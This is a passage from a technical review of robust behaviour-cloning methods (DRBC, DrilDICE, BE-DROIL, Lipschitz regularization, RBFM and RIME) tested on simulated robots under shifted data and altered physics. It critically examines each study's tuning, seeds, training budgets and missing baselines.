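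Seo and colleagues first tested this in Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent walks from a start to a goal. They resampled the expert's data so that one room or one action made up 40% of it, raising Room 3, for example, from 8.9%. The policy had too few features to copy the expert perfectly everywhere, so the weights mattered. When Room 3 was over-represented, BC scored 88.5, DRBC 88.7 and DrilDICE 95.0, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert. In the worst quarter of episodes, the scores were 55.3, 55.9 and 80.2. DrilDICE had the highest average score in all eight settings.

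For three simulated robots, they split the recorded states or actions into those near a representative point and those far from it, then drew 10%, 50% or 90% of the data from the near group. The table gives each robot's average score over the six settings. "Best-case weighting" is a control that uses the same constraint as DrilDICE but searches for the distribution with the lowest loss.

| Robot | BC | DRBC | Best-case weighting | DrilDICE |
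|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 26.3 | 31.5 | 12.4 | 55.9 |
| Walker2d | 24.2 | 34.2 | 6.5 | 69.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 36.1 | 23.5 | 4.6 | 46.0 |

DrilDICE had the highest score in 17 of the 18 settings. DRBC beat BC in nine settings and lost to it in all six HalfCheetah settings. (An appendix table lists two of DRBC's Walker2d scores as 8.1 and 7.7 instead of 45.1 and 46.0. The low values match those of best-case weighting, so they are probably a copying error.) The comparison may understate how well DRBC can perform, because Seo and colleagues tried radii only up to 0.1 on these robots, while Agrawal and colleagues used 0.2 to 0.6.

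The control shows how loosely the method enforces its constraint. If only one distribution satisfied the balance equation in practice, the best case and the worst case would be the same, and so would the two policies. In Four Rooms, the policies are nearly the same, with scores of 94.2 and 95.0 for the Room 3 data. On the robots, the scores differ by a factor of more than four, so the adversary must have had considerable freedom. The choice of distance also mattered, although it should not if only one distribution is permitted. Replacing soft TV with a smooth chi-square distance lowered DrilDICE's average over the 18 settings from 57.0 to 40.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that soft TV helps because its weights react more strongly to errors, which concentrates training on the transitions with the largest errors.

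In a second test, most of the data came from particular times within each run. DrilDICE did best in 11 of the 12 settings, and DRBC beat BC in five of them. With Walker2d data mostly from late in the run, BC scored 8.1, DRBC 18.0 and DrilDICE 48.2. For HalfCheetah, every method scored below 6 when the data came mostly from the middle or the end, because reweighting could not make up for having so little data from the early steps.

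DrilDICE also did better than the other methods on complete runs, particularly when there were few runs, so its advantage does not depend on uneven recording. Lower copying error does not fully explain the advantage either, since Seo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a policy's squared error and its score across the robot tests. They left testing under changed dynamics to future work.

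## Locomotion tests under altered gravity, stiffness and motor range

The main evidence on changed dynamics comes from a 2025 paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which compared BC, DRBC and BE-DROIL on four simulated robots. The design largely follows the original DRBC tests, which Panaganti and colleagues presented in 2023. As the simulated physics moved away from the nominal settings, DRBC held up better than BC on all four robots, and BE-DROIL held up best on three. It is less certain how much of this comes from the robust losses themselves.

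### Design

The experts are policies trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 and taken from a public collection, RL Baselines3 Zoo. All recordings come from the unaltered simulator and are short, equivalent to two to eight full runs of 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Recorded pairs | DRBC radius ρ | Initial learning rate, BC and DRBC | What the tests alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | gravity, joint damping, thigh-joint stiffness |
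| HalfCheetah | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.00001 | back-joint stiffness, joint damping, joint friction |
| Walker2d | 6,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | gravity, motor range, foot-joint damping |
| Ant | 8,000 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | ankle- and hip-joint stiffness, motor range |

Stiffness pulls a joint back to its resting angle, as a spring would. Damping resists movement in proportion to the joint's speed, while joint friction resists it with a constant torque. The motor range limits the commands a motor accepts.

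BC and DRBC use the same training setup except for the radius and the dual updates, so any difference in their performance comes from the robust loss or from chance differences between training runs. Each trained policy runs for 100 episodes in every altered simulator, and its score is the average total reward.

### Results for each robot

Agrawal and colleagues plot the scores as curves, without a table of values. On the hopper, BC's score dropped sharply as gravity, damping or stiffness increased, and the robot failed to stay upright even after moderate changes. DRBC was more resilient, but its score declined steadily. BE-DROIL's score stayed high over the whole range and declined only gradually under extreme settings.

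On Ant, a smaller motor range leaves less torque for recovering from disturbances that involve several legs. BC could no longer maintain a coherent gait. DRBC declined moderately but stayed mostly stable, and BE-DROIL's score was nearly constant. Agrawal and colleagues tuned BE-DROIL on Ant, so its results on the hopper and Walker2d are better evidence that the method works on other robots.

On Walker2d, the robot's legs fell out of step under BC and it often collapsed. DRBC kept the robot walking under moderate changes, but performance got worse as gravity and damping increased. With BE-DROIL, performance declined only mildly.

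HalfCheetah is the exception to BE-DROIL's lead. BC's score again dropped sharply and DRBC was more stable. BE-DROIL did best when the back joint's stiffness changed, but it declined more steeply than DRBC under higher damping and friction. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to tuning, because DRBC used a radius and learning rate chosen for HalfCheetah, while BE-DROIL used its settings from Ant. They add that small adjustments to BE-DROIL's learning rate and radius largely closed the gap in preliminary runs, but they don't report the scores.

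Tuning may also have favoured DRBC over BC. BC used the learning rates from the DRBC configuration, although a different rate might have suited it better. BC is also DRBC with a radius of 0, so if several radii, including 0, are tried and the one that scores best in the altered simulators is kept, DRBC will score at least as well as BC there, even if the differences are only noise. Agrawal and colleagues took the radii from the earlier DRBC work by Panaganti and colleagues and do not explain how they were chosen.

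### Training seeds

The 100 episodes have separate random seeds, but Agrawal and colleagues mention no repeated training. The standard deviations they report measure how much a trained policy's score varies between episodes, not how much the policy would change if training started from different random weights.

If each method was trained once per robot, the twelve comparisons of DRBC with BC involve only four independent pairs of policies, because all three altered parameters for a robot test the same pair. DRBC did better in all four, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if neither method had an advantage. The large gaps that Agrawal and colleagues describe make chance a less likely explanation, but repeated training of the same method can also produce large differences. In one of the uneven-recording tests by Seo and colleagues, BC averaged 30.4 on Walker2d over five repetitions,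 with a standard error of 7.1. That implies a standard deviation of about 16 between repetitions, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

### Length of training

Unfinished training could still cause some copying error after two million steps, which would normally be enough to rule it out. The learning rate for BC and DRBC shrinks by 10% every 10,000 steps, or by 5% on Walker2d. On the other three robots it falls to 0.5% of its initial value after 500,000 steps, so the remaining 1.5 million steps change the policy very little. The learning rates over the whole schedule add up to the equivalent of 100,000 steps at the initial rate, or 200,000 on Walker2d. HalfCheetah also starts at a tenth of the usual rate of 0.0001, so its total equals only 10,000 steps at that usual rate.

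Unfinished training could therefore account for part of BC's failures. It could also give DRBC an advantage even if both methods would eventually reach the same policy, because extra weight on badly copied states can speed up learning there, as it did for the rare handwritten digits. Training both methods at a constant learning rate until their losses stopped falling would show how much of DRBC's lead remains.

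BE-DROIL trains for only one million steps, but at a learning rate of 0.00005 with no decay listed, which is roughly equivalent to 500,000 steps at 0.0001. By this measure, it gets five times as much training as the other methods on the hopper and Ant, 2.5 times as much on Walker2d and 50 times as much on HalfCheetah. It also uses a different activation function, as well as the larger minibatches and randomly sampled actions mentioned earlier. The balance equation alone therefore can't explain its lead over DRBC, especially since an exact solution of BE-DROIL in a deterministic simulator would reproduce BC. More training isn't a full explanation either, because BE-DROIL trailed under two of the three changes on HalfCheetah, where its training advantage was largest. Running BE-DROIL's code with every weight fixed at 1 would separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the training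 setup.

### The expert's own score

A clone can fail in an altered simulator because it copies the expert badly or because the expert's actions no longer work. Write J₀ for the total reward in the nominal simulator and J_T for the total reward in the altered one. The clone's shortfall then splits into two parts:

J₀(expert) − J_T(clone) = [J₀(expert) − J_T(expert)] + [J_T(expert) − J_T(clone)].

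The first bracket is the expert's own loss from the change. The second is the loss from imperfect copying, which is the only part the DRBC objective is designed to reduce.

Suppose the expert scores 3,500 in the nominal simulator, and with stronger gravity BC scores 1,000 and DRBC 1,800. These numbers are invented, and their meaning depends on how the expert would do under the same gravity:

- If the expert would score 3,400, imperfect copying costs BC 2,400 points, and DRBC recovers a third of them.
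- If the expert would score 1,800, DRBC already matches it, and a more accurate copy would gain nothing.
- If the expert would score 1,000, BC already matches it. DRBC's extra 800 points must come from departures from the expert's behaviour that happen to suit the stronger gravity.

Agrawal and colleagues discuss the curves of the three cloning methods but don't mention the expert's score under any alteration. That score would be easy to measure, because the expert policies are public and 100 episodes per setting would be enough to compare the expert with the clones.

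The results on Ant partly make up for this. BE-DROIL learned only from the nominal expert's actions, yet its score barely changed when the motor range shrank. Actions close to the recorded ones therefore probably still work there, which suggests that BC collapsed because it copied the expert badly. The smaller range is unlikely to have increased BC's copying error in any given state, because if the simulator cuts off commands at the new limit, the gap between the clone's and the expert's torques can only shrink or stay the same. More likely, the weaker motors led BC into states where its copying was poor. On HalfCheetah under high damping and friction, even the best method may have lost much of its score, so a drop in BC's score there cannot be attributed to bad copying without the expert's curve.

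The written results also do not compare the methods in the nominal simulator, where nothing is altered. If DRBC already scores higher there, some of its later lead reflects better cloning in general, and it would be more informative to compare how far each method falls from its own nominal score. This is plausible with recordings this short, because Seo and colleagues found several cases in which DRBC beat BC without any change in dynamics. Training BC on more data would be a further control. If ten times as many nominal recordings kept BC upright under moderately stronger gravity, the robust loss would mainly be compensating for a small dataset.

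### Tests by other groups

Agrawal and colleagues, a second group, implemented DRBC and compared it with a rival method of their own. Seo and colleagues also implemented DRBC and compared it with their own method, DrilDICE, but under fixed dynamics. Their standard errors are more informative than counts of wins. DRBC beat BC by more than two standard errors of the difference in three of the 18 settings with rebalanced recordings, one with the hopper and two with Walker2d. It did worse than BC by more than two standard errors in four settings, all with HalfCheetah.

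The HalfCheetah results seem to conflict with those of Agrawal and colleagues, who found DRBC more stable than BC on that robot. The two studies tested different kinds of shift and used different settings. Seo and colleagues used smaller radii and the same learning rate for every robot. They also tested an unrestricted adversary, equivalent to a radius of 1. On HalfCheetah it averaged 30.0, below BC's score but above DRBC's. A radius between 0 and 1 thus did worse than either extreme, which suggests that training details, as well as the radius, influenced the result.

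The unrestricted adversary averaged 21.8 on the hopper and 22.3 on Walker2d, below both BC and DRBC, so limiting the adversary helped on these two robots. Seo and colleagues also ran a test using short segments of runs by a medium-quality policy instead of an expert. DRBC and DrilDICE both did well compared with the other methods.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and each curve Agrawal and colleagues describe concerns one particular change, such as stronger gravity or a stiffer joint. On a physical robot, several properties would change at once, and there would also be sensor noise, delays and wear.

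### Limiting how sharply the policy reacts

A simpler way to make cloning more robust is to limit how quickly the policy's action can change with the state. The policy's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in the action to the change in the state that causes it. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer of the network a trainable bound on how much it can amplify its input. The product of these bounds is an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, and training adds a penalty whenever the product exceeds a chosen target.

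The method was also tested against sensor errors, which leave the robot's dynamics unchanged but give the controller a state that is wrong by up to ε. Some errors are random. Others come from trained adversaries, including one that maximises the change in the policy's action and one that minimises future reward. Each method was trained with four random seeds on up to 70 recorded expert runs. The table gives the average total reward over 300 episodes, and its last two columns show results under the most damaging type of error. Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot with arms, and CartPole is a cart that balances a pole.

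| Task | ε | BC, no error | Lipschitz limit, no error | BC, worst error | Lipschitz limit, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The Lipschitz limit raised the worst-case reward by 11% on CartPole, 23% on the hopper, 51% on Humanoid and 63% on Walker2d, with almost no loss of reward when there were no sensor errors. Wu and colleagues also tested a method that trains the policy to act alike in a recorded state and an adversarially shifted copy of it. Its worst-case rewards were close to those of plain BC on all four tasks. The right limit depends on the task. If it is too high, the policy behaves like one trained with plain BC, and if it is too low, the policy performs worse even without sensor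 errors.

Wu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the reward a policy can lose to sensor errors. For deterministic policies, the bound requires the next-state distribution to change gradually, in TV distance, as the state and action change. A deterministic simulator violates that condition for the same reason that no kernel radius below 1 covers a change in friction. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the three robots in the table, and the evidence for the method on those robots comes from the measured rewards.

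A policy that withstands sensor errors may still fail when the dynamics change. A sensor error affects the robot only through the policy, so a policy that reacts less sharply directly reduces the error's effect, whereas stronger gravity acts on the robot whatever the policy does. A Lipschitz limit could still help when the robot reaches unrecorded states because, unlike reweighting the recordings, it keeps the actions there close to those in similar recorded states.

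But a Lipschitz limit can also prevent a policy from reacting as strongly as it needs to. In the earlier lean-angle example with motors at 30% strength, the controller must multiply the lean by more than 0.67 to stop it from growing. A policy with a limit of 0.5, which is enough to copy the nominal expert, could not do this even with the right demonstrations.

Neither study compares DRBC with a Lipschitz limit. Wu and colleagues did not alter the dynamics, and Agrawal and colleagues cite the Lipschitz method but do not use it as a baseline. Testing it alongside DRBC under altered gravity and stiffness would show whether DRBC offers more than ordinary policy smoothing.

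## Robust adaptation of a pretrained behaviour model

DRBC and BE-DROIL train a new network for each task, using only the few thousand recorded pairs for that task. A behaviour foundation model is first pretrained on a much larger collection of exploratory movements, without demonstrations. This produces a family of policies for one robot, each selected by a vector z. Imitating an expert then means finding the z whose policy best matches the demonstrations. In May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues ran this search with the two robust losses instead of the ordinary average. Their methods, RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy (RBFM stands for robust behaviour foundation model), lost less reward under altered physics than the ordinary search did. They also outscored DRBC and BE-DROIL, though much of that lead comes from pretraining. How much the robust losses can add depends on where the demonstrations came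 from.

### How a vector selects a policy

The model predicts how much discounted time the robot will spend in each future state s' if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π_z. It approximates this time with two learned vectors, F and B:

time in s' ≈ φ(s') F(s,a,z)·B(s').

Here φ(s') is the share of s' in the exploratory data. To predict the total reward, multiply the time in each state by the reward r(s') there and add up:

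total reward ≈ F(s,a,z) · [Σ φ(s') B(s') r(s')].

The vector in brackets depends on the reward but not on the current state or action. Setting z to this vector gives F(s,a,z)·z, and π_z picks the action that maximises this product. Every reward has its own z, and if the approximations were exact, π_z would be the best policy for that reward. If one coordinate of B were large in upright states and another were large in fast ones, a z with weight on the first would make the robot stand, and a z with weight on both would make it run upright. In practice the coordinates, of which Agrawal and colleagues use 50, seldom have such simple meanings.

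Demonstrations come without a reward, so the learner has to infer z from the expert's behaviour. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) tests several methods. The simplest averages B over the states the expert visited, which amounts to rewarding the robot for being in those states. Another starts from this average and adjusts z by gradient descent until π_z copies the expert's actions as closely as it can, while the pretrained networks stay fixed. The table gives average scores after one demonstration, as a percentage of the expert's reward, with the physics unchanged.

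| Robot | BC from scratch | Average of B | Average of B, then cloning over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5.6 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Quadruped | 28.4 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Cheetah | 28.3 | 61.3 | 44.4 |

Pretraining raised the Walker's score twelvefold. The difference would probably be smaller with more demonstrations, because Pirotta and colleagues found that BC depended most on how many it had. Cloning over z barely improved on the simple average for two of the robots and made the policy worse on the Cheetah.

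Pretraining does not prepare the model for a change in dynamics, because F and B describe the nominal environment and every π_z is optimised for it. According to *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, models of this kind fail to react when the dynamics change.

### The robust losses applied to z

The ordinary search, which Agrawal and colleagues call FB-IL, looks for the z whose policy has the lowest average imitation loss over the recorded states. RBFM-Light instead minimises DRBC's dual over z. It uses DRBC's training loop, except that the gradient step changes 50 numbers instead of a whole network. RBFM-Heavy minimises BE-DROIL's loss over z, so its adversary is constrained by the balance equation.

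In his doctoral summary, Agrawal describes a plan to make the whole model robust and warns that the worst-case dynamics may differ for every policy in it. The 2026 method avoids this problem by leaving pretraining unchanged. Its adversary only changes the state distribution of the demonstrated expert, so each task has one worst case. However, because pretraining is unchanged, the search can only choose among policies optimised for the nominal physics.

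The table compares the settings with those of DRBC and BE-DROIL in the same study.

| Method | Trains | Steps | Learning rate | Radius | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRBC | a network | 2,000,000 | 0.0001 or 0.00001, decaying | 0.3 to 0.6 | 5 h 23 min |
| BE-DROIL | a network | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | not listed | 6 h 10 min |
| FB-IL | z | 3,000 | 0.001 | none | 1 min |
| RBFM-Light | z | 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 5 min |
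| RBFM-Heavy | z | 5,000 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 10 min |

A radius of 0.8 is large. In each minibatch of 512 pairs, it makes RBFM-Light ignore the 409 pairs that the policy copies best and put 80% of the weight on the worst pair. Seo and colleagues had called an adversary with a radius of 1 overly pessimistic. RBFM-Light may do better, because any z gives a policy that pretraining has optimised for some reward. One badly copied pair can therefore move the robot to a slightly different gait, but it can't distort the policy as freely as it could distort an ordinary network.

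### Tests on three robots

The three simulated robots are the Walker, which has two legs and moves in a plane; the Quadruped, which has four legs and moves in three dimensions; and the Cheetah, a fast two-legged runner. Each has four tasks. The Walker and the Quadruped both have to stand, walk and run, and the Walker also has to flip and the Quadruped to jump. The Cheetah has to walk and run in both directions. Agrawal and colleagues altered each robot's physics in three ways.

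| Robot | Alteration | Most severe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Stronger gravity | 35% above normal |
| Walker | Heavier body | Twice the normal mass |
| Walker | Joint friction | 30 newton-metres per joint |
| Quadruped | Tilted gravity | 37 degrees from vertical |
| Quadruped | Softer ground | Contact forces build up 25 times more slowly |
| Quadruped | Clipped motor commands | 30% of the normal range |
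| Cheetah | Weaker motors | 30% below normal |
| Cheetah | Joint friction | 25 newton-metres per joint |
| Cheetah | Narrower joint movement | 60% of the normal range |

Agrawal and colleagues set some of these limits after trial runs. With motors 40% weaker, for example, the Cheetah could hardly move, so they stopped at 30%. Most of the tests therefore cover conditions in which a better policy can still help.

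DRBC's guarantee covers none of the alterations. At γ = 0.99, a state radius of 0.8 covers kernel distances of at most about 0.04, but each alteration has a kernel distance of 1 in a deterministic simulator.

For each task, the search used four demonstrations, about 4,000 pairs if each run lasted the usual 1,000 steps. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the search with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes per setting. This improves on the earlier locomotion tests, for which no repeated training is reported. But they repeated only the search for z, and the main results come from five pretrained models: three for the Walker, each from a different exploration algorithm, and one for each of the other robots. Pirotta and colleagues pretrained ten models per robot and found that scores varied little between them, although only under nominal physics.

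### Ranking and failures

In most settings, RBFM-Heavy scored highest, RBFM-Light came second and FB-IL lost the most reward as the alteration grew. The gaps were widest on the Cheetah, where moderate joint friction cut FB-IL's score almost to zero while RBFM-Heavy still moved well. With weaker motors, the methods' scores diverged at the first step of the sweep. On the Walker, the robust methods had their largest advantage in the flip, especially under stronger gravity or with a heavier body. On the Quadruped, their advantage was larger in running and jumping than in standing and walking, probably because four legs keep the robot fairly stable whatever the policy does. The ranking on the Walker was similar for all three exploration algorithms.

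Clipping the Quadruped's motor commands separated the three methods only at intermediate levels. Below a certain limit, performance collapsed for all three. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that no z could perform the task with so little command range. This is plausible, but the three methods searched for z using nominal demonstrations, so their failure doesn't prove it. Searching for z with the task's reward in the clipped simulator would show whether the model contains a policy that works.

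The robust losses also depend on a good pretrained model. Agrawal and colleagues pretrained Walker models on 100,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 recorded transitions and tested them on the flip task under changes in joint friction. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were erratic and no method was clearly ahead. The trends began to settle at 500,000, and a consistent ranking appeared only at 1,000,000. Even in the unaltered environment, the 100,000-transition model performed poorly, scoring much lower than the 500,000-transition model on all four Walker tasks.

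### The radius sweep

To choose the radius, Agrawal and colleagues tested RBFM-Heavy on the Quadruped's jump at radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 while making the ground increasingly soft. Policies trained with small radii scored higher on normal ground but lost reward quickly as it softened. Policies trained with larger radii scored slightly lower on normal ground but lost reward more slowly. The researchers judged 0.8 the best compromise and used it in all the other experiments.

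The sweep is better evidence for the robust loss than the ranking is, because its five runs differ only in the radius, as far as the paper describes them, while FB-IL and RBFM-Heavy differ in several settings besides the loss. But the sweep covers only one task and one alteration, and there is no similar sweep for RBFM-Light, which uses DRBC's loss.

It is also odd that the radius mattered, because RBFM-Heavy shares BE-DROIL's constraint, which leaves the adversary no choice in a deterministic simulator if Q is exact. The adversary must therefore have had a choice because Q was inexact. RBFM-Heavy's Q takes the 50 numbers in F as input and has two layers of 64 units. It has about 7,500 parameters, compared with about 74,000 for BE-DROIL's network on the Walker. Agrawal and colleagues made it small to save time, but a smaller network probably also fits the losses less closely and so gives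 the adversary more choice.

### Running time

The robust search took 5 minutes per task for RBFM-Light and 10 for RBFM-Heavy, while DRBC and BE-DROIL each took more than five hours. The search times exclude pretraining, which took about 14 hours on the same graphics card, so DRBC is faster for a single task. From the third task on the same robot, RBFM-Light takes less total time than DRBC (14 hours 15 minutes against 16 hours 9 minutes for three tasks), and RBFM-Heavy takes less than BE-DROIL. The RBFM methods also require someone to collect exploratory data, which DRBC does not need.

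DRBC could probably run much faster too. Because its learning rate decays, the two million steps on the Walker amount to only 200,000 at the initial rate. Those would take just over half an hour at the measured speed of about 10 milliseconds per step. A step of RBFM-Light takes about 60 milliseconds, three times as long as a step of FB-IL. If the search for λ causes this difference, sorting the 512 losses instead would remove most of it.

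### How much comes from pretraining

The published curves for DRBC and BE-DROIL cover only the Walker with a heavier body. In all four tasks, FB-IL, which has no protection against changed dynamics, scored well above both at normal mass and under moderate increases. BE-DROIL matched or slightly outscored FB-IL only at the highest masses. RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy outscored all three over the whole mass range.

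Most of the lead over DRBC at normal and moderately increased mass thus comes from something FB-IL also has, probably the exploratory data. This data contains a million transitions, compared with about 4,000 in the demonstrations, and includes many states that an expert would never visit. The pretrained policies have therefore learned sensible actions for those states, which DRBC can't learn by reweighting the demonstrations. These actions should help when a heavier body pushes the Walker off the expert's path, even though they were learned in the nominal environment.

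Another advantage of the pretrained model was that Agrawal and colleagues tested it every 20,000 steps during pretraining, with ten runs per task, and kept the version with the best overall reward. This took 50 rounds and 2,000 test runs per robot, although the study's stated aim is to learn from offline data alone. FB-IL and the two robust searches start from the selected version, so the selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. The paper describes no comparable step for DRBC or BE-DROIL.

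The choice of radius favoured the new methods too. DRBC's radii for the Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped are the earlier benchmark's values for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, which have different bodies and tasks. RBFM's radius of 0.8 came from a sweep on the Quadruped's jump on soft ground, one of the nine alterations in the test, so that alteration is not an independent test of RBFM-Heavy. The other eight are fairer because they played no part in the choice. A fair comparison would choose DRBC's radius in the same way.

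The comparison omits plain BC, which is needed to compare the benefit of DRBC's loss for a new network (DRBC minus BC) with its benefit after pretraining (RBFM-Light minus FB-IL).

### Whose demonstrations the model copied

Pirotta and colleagues trained a separate expert for each task with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3. No choice of 50 numbers is likely to reproduce such an expert exactly. They note that flaws in the model can keep the learner below the best possible performance even with unlimited demonstrations. The search then has to allow errors in some states to reduce them in others. A robust loss can change the policy in this situation, so adapting a pretrained model could suit DRBC's loss better than training a large network that can fit every recorded action.

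Agrawal and colleagues took their demonstrations from "a pretrained BFM" (behaviour foundation model) but do not specify which one. If it was the learner's own model, the expert was itself one of the policies π_z that the learner could choose, so the problem was realisable apart from noise. The objectives of FB-IL, RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy would then all have their minimum at the expert's z.

The paper only hints at which model produced the demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues used the selected version of each model for all later experiments, which may include producing the demonstrations. But the Walker had three models. If all three copied the same demonstrations, at least two were copying a different model, and the robust methods still performed best. If each model copied demonstrations it had produced itself, all three problems were realisable.

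If the problem were realisable and every search reached the minimum, the searches would find the same policy at every radius, and the five curves in the radius sweep would coincide. The curves differ, so either the demonstrations came from another model or the searches ended away from the expert's z. The second is quite possible, because the loss is not convex in z and gradient descent can get stuck. The searches also use policy smoothing, a small random noise in the learner's actions, which may keep the loss above zero.

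If the searches ended early, the learning rate and number of steps could explain part of the ranking. The optimiser, Adam, changes each coordinate of z by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and over the whole search each can move by about 3.0 in FB-IL, 2.5 in RBFM-Light and 1.5 in RBFM-Heavy. The most robust method can therefore move least from the starting point, which is the average of B over the expert's states. In tests by Pirotta and colleagues, that starting point already gave a good policy. On the Cheetah, where Agrawal and colleagues found the widest gaps, moving away from it lowered the score from 61.3% to 44.4%. The sweep over the radius suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because the learning rate presumably stayed the same throughout. Running FB-IL with RBFM-Heavy's learning rate and number of steps, and testing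 the starting point itself under altered physics, would separate the two effects.

A learner that fails to recover the expert's z can even outperform the expert. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) took the policies that four pretrained models supplied directly for a task and improved them by 10 to 40%. An expert that used such a policy would therefore leave room for improvement, but the imitation loss only trains the learner to match the expert. If the learner earned more reward than the expert under altered physics, it would be because its deviation from the expert happened to suit the new conditions.

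If the demonstrations did come from the learner's own model, the expert's z is known, and this is easy to check by measuring how far from that z each search ended and running the expert's z in the altered simulators. If RBFM-Heavy ended closer to that z than FB-IL did, it copied better. If it ended further away and still scored higher than the expert, its robustness came from not copying exactly.

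## Other responses to changed dynamics: several experts, stopping, and adaptive control

No training method can recover an action that its data do not determine. Goel and colleagues state that in the extreme case, where the expert visits entirely different states in the new environment, even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment do not determine the expert's actions in the new one.

To see why, suppose two experts act alike in every old state, but in the new states one always steers left and the other always steers right. Their recordings look the same, so a learner can't tell which one it is copying. If it steers left with probability p in the new states, its error rate is 1 − p for the first expert and p for the second, and at least one of these is a half or more. Over 1,000 new steps, the learner therefore makes at least 500 mistakes on average when copying one of the experts.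 DRBC can't do better, as the toy case of a state absent from the data showed. When old and new states partly overlap, the limit applies to the new ones, unless the learner can assume something about how the expert's actions in those states relate to its recorded actions.

Going further requires more information, which can come from experts in other environments, practice in a simulator, observations of the expert in the new environment, or a physical model of the robot.

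### Experts from several environments

Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, collect demonstrations under several versions of the physics. Their method, RIME, samples N environments, such as a hopper at 50% and at 150% of normal gravity, each with its own expert. The learner also practises in all N environments during training. The objective is to minimise the average of

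Σⱼ λⱼ(s) JS(π(·|s), πⱼ(·|s))

over the states s that the learner itself visits in the N environments. Here πⱼ is the policy of expert j, the weights λⱼ(s) add up to one, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike DRBC's objective, this one includes the learner's own drift and the actions that suit altered physics.

Nobody knows what the experts would do in most of the states the learner visits, so Chae and colleagues first tried cloning an expert and using the clone's actions as a substitute. Across ten random seeds in a single environment, the learner usually either came close to the expert's performance or failed completely. They attribute the failures to the clone choosing poor actions in states its expert had not covered.

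RIME instead trains discriminators, networks that distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator Dᵢⱼ(s,a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from expert j and not from the learner in environment i. Training then adjusts the policy to minimise

Σᵢ E[ maxⱼ log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s,a)) ].

The maximum selects the expert that the learner resembles least at that state and action. RIME therefore takes a worst case over experts, whereas DRBC takes one over state distributions. The derivation leaves out differences between the states that the learner and the experts visit, but correcting for them gave almost the same results on most tasks.

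Whether one policy can copy several experts depends on how far their actions conflict. In the lean-angle example, the expert at full motor strength applies u = −0.5x, which multiplies the lean by 0.7 per step. At 30% strength, an expert who wants the same recovery applies u = −1.67x. A learner that observes only the lean must respond the same way in both cases. The average of the two experts' responses, u = −1.08x, multiplies the lean by 0.12 at full strength and by 0.88 at 30%, so the robot recovers in both cases. If the weaker motor has less than about 9% strength, no single multiple of x lets the robot recover in both cases, and the learner would have to estimate the motor strength while acting.

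Chae and colleagues tested RIME on the same four types of robot as in the DRBC experiments, with experts at 50% and 150% of normal gravity and 50 recorded runs from each. They measured the total reward at 21 gravity settings across that range. Each cell in the table gives the average reward over the 21 settings, followed by the lowest.

| Robot | RIME | Worst expert per environment | Single discriminator | BC on all demonstrations |
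|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,887 / 2,332 | 2,020 / 1,354 | 1,798 / 959 | 1,130 / 649 |
| Walker2d | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 971 / 313 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 / 3,712 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 1,300 / −18 |
| Ant | 4,402 / 3,910 | 3,788 / 2,715 | 3,614 / 2,857 | 2,334 / 1,989 |

The second method uses RIME's discriminators but selects one worst expert for each environment, rather than for each state and action. The third pools all experts and trains one discriminator against them. Both methods train by interacting with the two environments, while BC trains without any interaction.

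BC came last on every robot although it had demonstrations from both extremes. So recording the expert under several conditions covers more states but isn't enough to make cloning work, probably because the experts' actions conflict and the clone still drifts. The policy also has to practise under the altered physics. Chae and colleagues tested a variant of RIME that had demonstrations from three gravities but practised only at normal gravity. It did better than imitation in a single environment but still failed at other gravities.

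The single-environment baseline was GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), the discriminator method on which RIME builds. GAIL policies did well only near the gravity they were trained at, and on the hopper that range was very narrow. Ant is less sensitive to gravity, but midway between the two training gravities RIME still scored higher than the single-environment policies did at their best.

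The study also reports the experts' scores, which the DRBC tests lack. On the hopper, RIME's average was about a fifth lower than the experts' scores of 3,717 and 3,620 at the two training gravities. On Ant, RIME's average was higher than both experts' scores.

RIME needs few demonstrations. With 5 recorded runs per environment instead of 50, the hopper's average fell to 2,323, while Ant's rose slightly to 4,563. RIME also copes with two changes at once. With experts at the four extreme combinations of gravity and mass, it averaged 3,043 on the hopper, compared with 500 for BC. However, it needs a lot of practice, taking 10 million simulated steps when one property varied and 5 million when two did.

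### Practice against an opponent

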